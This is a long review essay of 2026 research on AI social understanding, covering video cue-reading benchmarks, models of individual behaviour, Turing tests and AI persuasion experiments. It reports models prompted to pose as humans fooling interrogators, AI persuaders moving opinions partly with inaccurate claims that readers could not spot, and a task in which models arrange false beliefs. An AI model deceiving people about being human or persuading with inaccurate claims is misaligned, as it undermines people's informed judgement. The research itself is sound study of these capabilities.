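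The best video model, a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, also had a strong bias towards answering "strangers". It correctly identified 44 of the 48 pairs of strangers but only 20 of the 48 pairs who knew each other. On a standard measure that discounts bias towards either answer, it told the two kinds of pair apart almost as well as the human majority did. On the usual statistical assumptions, it would have got about 71 percent right without its bias. Its developers could correct that bias without teaching it anything new about people.

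In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning*, Lorenzo-Louis, Luvison and Ivaldi (2026) used 100 short recordings of people passing Shelfy, a robot that holds a tray. The recordings were made from the robot's point of view, and the task was to judge whether the person was about to take something from the tray or put something on it. The person did so in 25 recordings. The other 75 ended when the person was closest to the robot, so nobody could solve the task from proximity alone.

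The score combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) with recall (the share of real interactions that got a "yes"), using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Answering "yes" every time gives a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.40. People who watched the video averaged 0.77, but only 0.57 when they saw just a moving stick figure on a still picture of the room. Gaze, hands and other details missing from the stick figure evidently helped them.

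The best model also scored 0.57, using a single still picture of the person. With video instead, it scored 0.47. The video's much lower resolution may explain some of this drop, but the model also did worse with the video and the sharp picture together (0.52) than with the picture alone. In their written reasoning, models that saw the video often considered little more than whether the person was approaching.

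The gap between people and machines is larger here than in *FriendBench*, but Lorenzo-Louis and colleagues call their results preliminary. Only five people watched the videos. The researchers tested models that a robot might plausibly use, including two very small ones, but not the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic. They also tightly limited how much the models could reason. When they raised the limit for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, its score rose slightly, from 0.48 to 0.51.

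In a related study by Parreira, Ju and colleagues at Cornell, models and people had to predict how a situation would turn out, either from a video of it or from the faces of people watching it. The models did well with videos of the situation but made less use of the onlookers' faces. People can understand a wince without a rule, so this is the sort of weakness we would expect if the objection were right. But an onlooker's face may simply contain less information about what happens next than the scene does.

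### Is the difficulty social or visual?

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, published in October, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap between people and the newest models. They wrote 522 questions about photographs and silent videos, each of which requires the viewer to infer something the picture doesn't directly show, such as why someone stops running after a bus or whether a car would fit between two others. People answered 93.1 percent correctly. The best of 25 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 percent correctly with the picture and 6.6 percent without it.

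The questions fall into four groups. One of them, the social group, has 110 questions about what people want, believe or feel, or about roles and manners. Of the 25 models, 21 scored lowest on these questions, which looks like good evidence that people are especially hard for models to understand.

| Percentage correct | Time and causes | Objects and space | People | Patterns and consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
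| People | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 |

But the human participants also found the social questions slightly harder than most of the others. GPT-6 Astra was 43 points behind them on social questions and 41 points behind on questions about objects and space, a difference far too small to be meaningful with only 110 social questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash was further behind on objects and space (57 points) than on social questions (49). Averaged over all 25 models, the gap was about 65 points on social questions and 60 on the rest. Three quarters of the social questions used video, compared with about a third of the others, and nearly all the models did worse on video, so the format may explain part of the remaining difference.

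The models are therefore bad at interpreting scenes in general, and only slightly worse when the scene is about people. This fits Moravec's paradox, since vision is an evolutionarily old skill, but it gives little support to the idea that modelling minds is a separate problem.

The mistakes support the same conclusion. One question asks why a man in green isn't crossing the road when nothing is in his way. GPT-6 Sol, a weaker OpenAI model, answered that he was walking along with the parade. He had actually stopped to photograph the marching band and was holding up a phone or camera with both hands. Anyone who notices what he is holding will understand why he isn't crossing, but the model apparently missed it.

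Guo and colleagues sorted more than 8,500 wrong answers by cause. On questions about what someone thinks or wants, 39 percent of the errors came from missing the decisive cue and 22 percent from mistaking one person or object for another. Only 23 percent came from misreading an intention, a feeling or a relationship. These figures are rough because a language model assigned the causes by comparing each wrong answer with the correct one.

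A better test is to let a model re-examine the pictures. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could use a program to crop and enlarge them, its score rose by 22 points on social questions and by 15 on questions about objects and space. It also spent far more time reasoning, so closer inspection may not explain the whole gain. But if its main difficulty had been understanding people it could already see clearly, its score on social questions should have risen least.

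There are two reasons to be careful with the headline figures. Most of the researchers work for Elorian, an AI start-up, or for Scale AI, which sells human-labelled data and evaluations to AI developers and so benefits if models seem to need more of them. Guo and colleagues also kept a question only if every reviewer agreed on the answer, which removed about 85 percent of the questions they had written and was bound to give people a high score.

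In one question that passed review, viewers have to say who is paying the least attention in a meeting. The official answer is a woman looking down, while GPT-6 Astra chose a man looking at the camera. The reviewers presumably had good grounds for agreeing, but people also look down to take notes, and nobody asked the woman whether she was paying attention. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such questions measure agreement with their annotators, not the truth about the people in the pictures. In *FriendBench*, where the answers were facts, the average person got 61 percent.

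The automated grader is less of a worry. Claude Opus 5 marked the answers against a written list of requirements, without seeing the pictures. Models from OpenAI and Google marked a sample of the same answers and agreed with Claude more than 95 percent of the time, and Claude did not favour its own answers. All three would still mark a sensible answer wrong if the official answer was mistaken.

Scores on the social questions are also rising quickly from one model to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 27 percent of them right and GPT-6 Astra 46 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 got 14 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 got 35 percent.

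### From pixels to a description

An older study suggests where the difficulty lies. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second videos of people doing things, mostly together. Volunteers had rated each video on qualities such as how much the people were communicating or acting jointly and how pleasant the scene was. For each of more than 350 models, the researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, used 200 of the videos to fit a formula that predicted these ratings from the model's activations, then tested it on the other 50.

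Many of the vision models predicted ratings of the physical scene, such as how large the space was, about as well as possible, given how much the volunteers disagreed with each other. They were much worse at predicting the social ratings. Language models did better at those, although they received only people's one-sentence descriptions of the videos.

The comparison is unfair to the vision models, because whoever wrote the descriptions had already recognised what was in the scene. But it shows that the hard part was getting from the pixels to the words, because even the fairly simple language models of the time could predict much of what people thought about a scene once somebody had described it.

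The study doesn't show what a current multimodal model can do, because its models all date from 2024 or earlier and the researchers examined the information in the models' activations without asking them any questions. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) re-examined the same models and suggests that some of the missing information is quite simple, such as where people are in three dimensions and how their bodies are positioned. If so, researchers can now write down some of the cues that Dreyfus thought would resist formal description, even though the people who use them can't.

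Models also often receive less of a video than people see. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, the OpenAI and Anthropic models received two still frames per second, up to a maximum of 500. At that rate, a glance lasting a fifth of a second has a 40 percent chance of appearing in a frame. In the longest video, at 28 minutes, the frames are more than three seconds apart. GPT-6 Astra's score on the videos rose by about 18 points when the researchers raised the maximum from 10 frames to 500. In the test with Shelfy, the best model's score on video rose from 0.37 to 0.47 when it received eight frames per second instead of two. Faster sampling takes more computing power, but it doesn't require anyone to discover rules for interpreting glances.

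### Too few recordings

The shortage of good examples may last longer. The 250 videos in the Johns Hopkins study total twelve and a half minutes. Shelfy's recordings contain 375 interactions. The video test in *Social Signal Bench* includes only six sales calls and four long conversations between two people. Ravi and colleagues had other recordings of these kinds but no right to redistribute them, so they could not release them for training.

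Larger collections do exist. *FriendBench* took its clips from Seamless Interaction, a Meta collection of more than 4,000 hours of people talking in pairs. By comparison, a three-year-old who has been awake twelve hours a day has had about 13,000 waking hours, many of them with people who were responding to her. The internet has vastly more hours of video than either, but much of it shows people performing for a camera, and hardly any of it comes with a reliable record of what they were thinking.

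A system that only watches recordings can learn that people often look away before they disagree, but not what the speaker would have done if the listener had smiled at that moment. Language models learned to converse partly from people's reactions to their replies, but nobody has yet collected reactions to a machine's nods and glances on anything like that scale. Robots and video assistants could start collecting these reactions once enough people use them and agree to be recorded.

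## Can machines learn what is particular to one person?

More recordings of nods and glances would teach a system what they mean in most people, but it could still misread a man who nods whenever he is listening, whether or not he agrees. Such errors matter because daily life consists mostly of dealing with particular people. Personalised chess models show that a machine can learn one player's habits from recorded games, but few people leave such a tidy record of what they do.

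David Deming, an economist at Harvard, made a version of this objection in 2026 based on efficiency. He cites an estimate that AI models learn from several thousand to a million times as much data as people do. For most tasks this doesn't matter much, because a machine that has learned a task once can repeat it for everyone at almost no cost. But Deming argues that what a machine learns about one person is of little use with the next, so it has to learn again for each person and keep learning as the relationship changes. He accepts that machines may one day be better than people at social tasks too, but argues that people will still have a comparative advantage there, meaning that they will be less far behind machines at social tasks than at others.

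To show how little information people need, he describes an experiment in which participants watched six to eight short interactions among five characters. The participants worked out who was in charge, who were friends and who mentored whom, and correctly predicted how characters they had never seen together would behave.

The estimate of a million doesn't suit this argument, however, because it compares what a person and a model need to learn a skill from scratch, and neither starts from scratch with a new acquaintance. A language model can read a page about a customer and use it in its next reply without retraining. The argument should instead consider how much evidence the model needs about this customer, given what it already knows about people.

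### Combining the rule with the exception

Suppose people arrive at meetings five minutes late on average. Some are habitually later than others, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes between people, and each person also varies from day to day, with a standard deviation of 10. A new colleague has been *m* minutes late on average over *n* meetings. If both kinds of variation follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of her habitual lateness is

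(*n* × *m* + *k* × 5) / (*n* + *k*), where *k* = 10² / 5² = 4.

Knowledge of people in general therefore counts for as much as four meetings with her. If she was 15 minutes late on average over the first four, the estimate is 10 minutes. After sixteen meetings with the same average, the estimate rises to 13 minutes because the general rule carries less weight.

The formula works the same way for a person or a machine. It also shows that meeting other people does help with a new one. You learn how much people vary, and so how quickly to abandon the rule, though not whether the new person is late. A system that deals with millions of people is well placed to learn how much they vary, but it also needs to notice when someone is an exception. The experiment Deming relies on most suggests that language models can't do this.

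### Greedy, cautious and contrary players

The experiment uses a game from Oriel FeldmanHall's laboratory, described in Brown University's *Study reveals how humans learn hidden motives to achieve accurate social prediction*. An observer watches a player repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with a stranger, and predicts each choice. The player and the stranger each get 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *T* and the other gets *S*. *T* and *S* change every round.

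A greedy player goes for the highest pay-off, while a cautious one avoids the lowest. The researchers also programmed two contrary players, each of which does the opposite of one of these.

| | *T* = 12, *S* = 2 | *T* = 12, *S* = 7 | *T* = 8, *S* = 2 | *T* = 8, *S* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| Cautious | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
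| Opposite of greedy | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Opposite of cautious | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

All four cooperate half the time, so an observer can't do better than chance just by counting how often a player cooperates, and has to work out the player's motive instead.

Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, gave this game to several recent language models. The models predicted players with human motives about as accurately as people do. But their accuracy did not improve over the rounds, and Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the models missed the statistical patterns in the players' choices. According to Deming, the models were slightly better than people at predicting the familiar types and much worse at predicting the contrary ones. He infers that they were applying prior expectations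 about how a sensible person behaves, rather than learning about the player.

That may be right, but people also do badly with contrary players. The 150 people in the first Brown experiment correctly predicted 72 percent of the greedy and cautious players' choices, but only 47 percent of the contrary players' choices, slightly worse than tossing a coin. In the last column of the table, cooperating is better for the player whatever the stranger does, yet both contrary players defect. Hardly anyone behaves like this, so it is reasonable to be slow to believe that someone does. Among the familiar types, people predicted 87 percent of the greedy player's choices but only 56 percent of the cautious player's.

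The results on transfer are harder to explain away. In another Brown experiment, people first watched a greedy or a cautious player, then became that player's employer in a new game. The employee could work or shirk, and the employer could pay to inspect. On average, people would pay $20.10 to inspect the greedy employee and $15.11 to inspect the cautious one, although they had never seen either at work. They were applying what they had learned about the player in the first game. The language models didn't apply the player's motive to the new game, even though, by Deming's account, the researchers told them that such traits persist.

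### A newer model and its opponents

Deming warned that the newest models might already do better, since he had found no social reasoning tests on models of GPT-5's generation. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report such a test in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. People and models played 150 rounds of the inspection game as the employee, against a program that adapts to what the employee seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's chat model and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less, and the first two hardly ever changed their choice.

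The second game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at order zero, one or two. A player can beat them reliably only by reasoning exactly one level deeper. GPT-5 adjusted to all three programs within games of 40 rounds, while people clearly adjusted only to the simplest and partly to the next. GPT-5 also scored higher than people against every opponent, and it did better as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people did worse.

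This contradicts any general claim that language models can't learn about an opponent from a short record. The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, though. People had three seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 could reason at length with the history in front of it. People also met the three opponents one after another and had to notice each change, whereas each copy of GPT-5 faced only one. The opponents differed from each other in a single number, whereas coworkers differ in many ways. Sohail and colleagues also did not test whether GPT-5 could use what it had learned about an opponent in a different game.

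Results from GPT-4.1, an older model, suggest that part of the difficulty is using knowledge rather than acquiring it. When the researchers asked it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own, its average pay-off per round rose from 0.37 to 0.56, about the human level. *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?* (2024) had already made this point about functional theory of mind. We can't assume, as we do with people, that a language model able to predict a partner will act on the prediction.

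### What counts as predicting a person?

The models in these games were general-purpose. Other researchers have built systems specifically to predict people, and some report impressive accuracy. To judge whether such a system has learned what is particular to one person, we have to look at how the researchers measure its accuracy.

Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur, published in *Nature* in 2025, by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people actually did, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, and models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments scored 0.56. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 64 and 57 percent.

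Centaur's input includes a person's earlier choices in the same experiment, so it could learn that this person, say, avoids risks. But its score doesn't measure how much it does so, because the score would also improve if Centaur learned a general pattern, such as that most people switch after a loss. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University later removed the task instructions from some of the experiments and found that Centaur often still did better than the psychologists' models. It had apparently learned regularities in how people's choices follow one another, which it could use without a description of the task.

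In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford tried to reproduce individuals with a language model. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. The model then received one person's transcript and, as that person, answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Its answers matched the person's own 69 percent of the time. The participants themselves gave the same answers two weeks later only 81 percent of the time. Park and colleagues divided 69 by 81 and reported that the model was 85 percent as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers.

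Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, because a model can't be expected to predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. But it makes a high score easier to get than most readers would expect. In a yes-or-no survey, for example, 70 percent of people might give the more popular answer to each question, and people might repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time. A program that always gave the popular answer would be right 70 percent of the time. Dividing 70 by 80 gives it an average score of about 88 percent, even though it has learned nothing about any individual participant.

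Most questions in the real survey have more than two answers, so this trick would work less well there. For comparison, Park and colleagues also tested agents given only a person's age, sex, race and political leaning, which scored 71 percent on the same scale. The interview therefore added 14 points, a real gain in knowledge of individuals but much smaller than the headline figure suggests. In games where people divided money or decided whether to trust a stranger, the agents given interviews had no clear advantage over the others.

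A stricter method compares people with one another on a single question. For example, if Ann gives more to charity than Bob, it tests whether the model of Ann also gives more than the model of Bob. Always predicting the average earns no credit, because every prediction is the same. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues at Columbia used this method on "digital twins", language models that had each received one person's answers to about 500 questions. Across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the twins and the people they modelled was about 0.2, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation between people. The twins' answers were only modestly closer to people's answers than those the same language model gave without personal information.

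So the same kind of system can seem to know someone well or hardly at all, depending on how it is scored. The term "digital twin" adds to the confusion. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025), the twin is a copy of an experiment rather than a person. The paper reports that Llama closely reproduces the pattern of cooperation in a whole population, which is useful for designing experiments but not for predicting which participant will cooperate.

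Language models also tend to vary less than the people they stand in for. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking 75 percent of a sum of money. Each model mostly made the same choices every time, and most models played the same way even when the researchers changed what happened if nobody took the money. The models matched people better when the researchers specified a social value orientation, meaning how much weight someone gives to other people's gains. One relevant fact about a person can evidently help a model, if someone supplies it.

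### Sometimes even the average is wrong

All of this assumes that a model at least knows what most people do. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested this for everyday misbehaviour in *Beyond Right and Wrong*. Their collection, NormReact, has 450 situations in which someone breaks a social rule, such as by wearing a friend's underwear. They asked 871 Americans how the culprit and onlookers would feel, and what the onlookers would and should do. Then they put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

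People's answers depended heavily on how close the onlooker was to the culprit. They expected family and close friends to confront the culprit in 35 percent of cases and to do nothing in 22 percent. For strangers, the figures were 8 and 60 percent. The models predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and telling the culprit off, where people expected onlookers to let the matter go. When asked what an onlooker should do, the models shifted from predicting gossip to recommending open confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

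The models also chose some feelings that people considered normal less often than people did. People expected a culprit's family and friends to feel some shame or guilt, and these made up about 19 percent of the emotions they chose for close onlookers. In the models' choices, the share was between 4 and 11 percent.

The models averaged only 0.48 when predicting whether a stranger would punish the culprit in any way, on the same kind of combined score as in the test with the robot Shelfy. The result is low partly because this score falls when the outcome being predicted is rare. Someone who predicts punishment every time scores 0.88 if it happens in 78 percent of cases, but only 0.57 if it happens in 40 percent. The models also predicted too much punishment, which is better evidence than the low score that they misjudged strangers.

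The human answers are also expectations, since nobody observed what onlookers did. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If so, the models exaggerate a mistake that people already make, and are further from actual behaviour than the comparison with human answers suggests. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that the models' training text contains more outrage than everyday tolerance, or that developers reward decisive answers and clear condemnation.

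A wrong average also makes it harder to learn about individuals. Suppose an observer believes that people are usually 15 minutes late, when the true figure is 5. After four meetings with an exactly average colleague, the observer will estimate that the colleague is usually 10 minutes late, and after sixteen, 7 minutes late. Similarly, a model that starts from the assumption that everyone is punitive will need many examples to identify a tolerant person, and may never get that many.

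### How well do people read one another?

It is fairer to compare these systems with ordinary people than with a perfect judge of character. In the 1980s and 1990s, the American psychologist William Ickes developed a method for measuring how accurately people infer each other's thoughts and feelings. Two people talk while a hidden camera records them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Someone else watches the same recording, guesses what the person was thinking or feeling at each stop, and is scored on how close each guess is.

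When people guess what someone was thinking and are scored against what that person wrote down, strangers get about 20 percent of the possible points. Close friends and married couples get 30 to 35 percent, and hardly anyone gets more than 60. Knowing someone for years therefore raises scores by roughly half or more, but still leaves most of their passing thoughts unguessed. The test is demanding because a sensible guess can still miss what the person wrote down. It also relies on people to remember their thoughts accurately and report them honestly.

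In one of Ickes's studies, people watched recordings of clients talking to a therapist and guessed what the clients were thinking. Their guesses became more accurate the longer they watched a client, and improved faster if they learned after each guess what the client had really been thinking. This is the kind of learning about an individual that Deming describes, and it took less than an hour of tape.

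Lie detection is a simpler test because each statement is either true or false. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies with more than 24,000 judges. Without special aids or training, the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, because people tend to believe what they hear. In a later analysis, Bond and DePaulo found that judges hardly differ in skill, but speakers differ a great deal in how honest they seem. Some people look shifty when they are telling the truth. People are supposed to be good at learning such exceptions to general rules, but the judges usually saw each speaker too briefly to learn them.

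These figures weaken the argument that people are especially good at understanding individuals. They can't be compared directly with the twins' correlation of 0.2 or the agents' 85 percent, because the tasks are too different. Testing whether a machine understands Ann less well than her friends do would require asking her friends to fill in the same questionnaire.

### Would a longer memory help?

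A chatbot that forgets each conversation when it ends can't get to know anyone. Forgetting was once a large part of the machine's disadvantage, but it is a product limitation, and developers have since added stored notes and searchable records of earlier conversations. People speak well over 10,000 words a day, or several million a year. That is more than a model can conveniently reread before every reply, but very little to store and search. If a machine can consult such a record with little computation, getting to know each new person may take too little work to support Deming's argument.

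A record is useful only if it contains the right evidence. Shapira, Madmon and Reichart found that the history of earlier rounds is key to predicting what people do in repeated persuasion games, and that language models predict much better when they capture how choices depend on it. But more of the same evidence soon adds little. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 percent of each interview, their agents' score fell only from 85 to 79 percent. The Columbia twins had 500 answers each and were still of little use for predicting how the people they modelled would behave in new studies.

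For example, in the Brown game, someone who has watched a thousand rounds in which *T* is 12 and *S* is 2 can't tell the greedy player from the cautious one, because both always defect. A single round with a different *S* is enough to tell them apart. Likewise, a thousand messages about spreadsheets may reveal less about how a colleague handles bad news than one conversation on the day she gets some.

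Friends see each other in many such situations, at work, at weddings and in hospital, and can create new ones by asking a question or making a joke. A chatbot can ask questions too, but it mostly learns what its user chooses to type. Cameras in glasses could record much more, if the user and everyone else in view agreed. Without such recordings, a machine may know less about someone than a friend does mainly because it has observed them in fewer situations.

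What a system remembers about a person may also be out of date. A woman who refused every invitation during her first year with a baby might welcome one now, and a system with a perfect record of her refusals still has to work out how much they count. In the lateness example, each person's habit stays fixed, so old and recent meetings should count equally. If habits can change, older meetings should count for less, and how much less depends on the person.

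## Does success in conversation and persuasion refute the claim?

Someone chatting with a stranger online has no shared history to draw on and has to rely on what people in general are like. Language models now do very well in this situation. People often take the models for human, and the models shift people's opinions further than debating champions do. These successes are the most direct challenge to the claim, because in 2013 Frey and Osborne cited the failure of chat programs to pass for human as evidence that computers lacked social intelligence.

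### Which witness is human?

In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 students and 158 people recruited online, after registering their hypotheses. The interrogator chatted with both on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine.

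| System | Instructions | All games | Students | Recruited online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 | Persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 | Minimal | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 | Minimal | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | None | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | Minimal | 21 | 17 | 25 |

Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that follows hand-written rules, so they weren't just guessing. In another experiment with 15-minute games, interrogators chose GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59 percent of the time and Llama 56 percent.

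The minimal instructions told a model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so people had already worked out part of what interrogators would find convincing. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out how to do so.

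A persona alone wasn't enough, though, because the model had to reply sensibly to whatever interrogators asked. In half of the games, they asked about topics such as opinions, emotions, humour and experiences. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine, perhaps because people have written so much about experiences like being in love. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions.

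A machine can appear human more often than a human does because interrogators choose the witness who better fits their idea of a person, and some people fit it badly. The human witnesses had no instructions to play a character, and might have done better with some. Interrogators who chose a witness because it didn't know something were also right more often than most, so to pass as human, a model has to avoid showing more knowledge than a person would have.

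The result refutes any prediction that machines still could not pass for human in a short typed chat. It is weaker evidence that machines model the person they are talking to, because GPT-4.5 played the same introverted young person for every interrogator.

### Debating champions and fundraisers

Persuasion seems to require more knowledge of the listener, since an argument that convinces one person may annoy another. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in four preregistered experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something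 unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

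The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting 2,888 participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and 18 canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. Cicero, the 2022 Diplomacy program, was poor at persuasion, so machines have improved a great deal in four years.

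Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation several months later.

### Persuading without knowing the listener

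The researchers had told the models to persuade by supplying information. The models' messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In another comparison, the researchers limited the AI's messages to about the debaters' length and speed. By then, 43 of the debaters had spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The limited AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive.

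Slowing the AI had cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of people and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

A persuader who makes enough claims may not need to know the listener. Suppose each claim has a 5 percent chance of being the one that changes a listener's mind. Then a persuader who makes 12 claims succeeds 46 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^12), and one who makes 37 succeeds 85 percent of the time. A persuader who understands the listener well enough to choose claims that are twice as likely to work, but has time for only 12, succeeds 72 percent of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this possibility,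 but their data can't distinguish it from other explanations, such as that a long list makes a case look strong.

The debaters may have chosen their claims better. Even after coaching, they made only about four or five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as the slowed AI, which made 12. Still, a machine that equals champion debaters at their own pace has reached human level at persuading strangers by text. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Persuading a stranger may therefore take less understanding of that person than we tend to think, for humans as well as machines.

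Experiments on personalised messages test this more directly, with mixed results. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than human debaters when it received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, but not otherwise. Hackenburg and others published a much larger study in *Science* the same year, with nearly 77,000 participants. They found that personalisation added less than one percentage point on average, while instructing models to supply information helped considerably more.

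The large study shows that a model can be very persuasive without a profile of its listener, but these studies don't show that knowing the listener is useless. A few facts about someone's age and politics reveal little about what that person believes or fears. A model without such facts can still adapt to the listener's replies, so even the "unpersonalised" conversations may have involved some social modelling.

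### Predicting a move without using the prediction

Other researchers have measured adaptation separately from prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, from functional theory of mind, which is adapting to them. They argue that most existing tests measure only the literal kind. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from 2026, calls the difference the "knowing-doing gap".

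Riemer and colleagues measure functional theory of mind by regret, which adds up over *T* rounds how much less a player earned than the best possible response would have:

regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ), for *t* = 1 to *T*

Here *r*ₜ is the player's reward in round *t*, and *r*\*ₜ is the reward from the best response. In one test, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The safe strategy of choosing at random has a regret of 1 per round against this opponent, because the right counter-move would win every time.

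| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 97% | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version | 64% | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted almost all of its opponent's moves in rock, paper, scissors but still played little better than chance, because it chose the three moves about equally often. Even when told the opponent's next move, Llama 3 had a regret of 0.24 per round, which fell to 0.15 when the prompt stressed maximising its reward.

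The version of DeepSeek-R1 that had learned to reason at length before answering had the opposite problem. It played almost perfectly but predicted its opponent badly when asked. It did much worse against a tit-for-tat opponent, which responds to the other player's moves, with a regret of 0.91 compared with 0.22 for the simple program.

Riemer and colleagues say that functional theory of mind doesn't require an explicit model of the other player, because a player can learn what works without representing why. By this definition, a program that keeps a small table of past moves and rewards has better functional theory of mind than Llama 2. That is a reasonable description of performance in this game, but the program can't do other things that involve understanding people, such as comforting a friend. The models are also old, and GPT-5 has since adapted well to more sophisticated opponents.

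### Arranging what Sally sees

In the marble story, an observer only has to say where Sally will look. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could cause her mistake. A model receives a goal such as "Sally believes the marble is in the basket, and the marble is in the box". It can send characters into or out of rooms and move objects, but it can't tell them anything. One solution is to let Sally see the marble in the basket, send her out, and then move the marble to the box. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or require one character to hold a belief about another's belief.

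GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform people. In the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded in 350 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 209, and people scored between the two. Only 40 people took part, and only one person attempted each task. They used a click-and-drag interface, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks.

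For each goal, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal was met and asked the models questions about it. GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions of the test, but it often succeeded on different goals. In 74 of the false-belief tasks it brought about the right beliefs but got at least one question wrong, and in 62 it answered every question correctly but failed to bring about the right beliefs. Its score on the written questions is therefore a poor guide to which situations it can bring about the right beliefs in.

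GPT-5 was also less consistent than people when the same belief problems were set in a hotel, in a hospital or at a wedding. Its success rate typically varied by about five percentage points between settings, compared with about one for people. This suggests that it relied partly on the wording or the setting.

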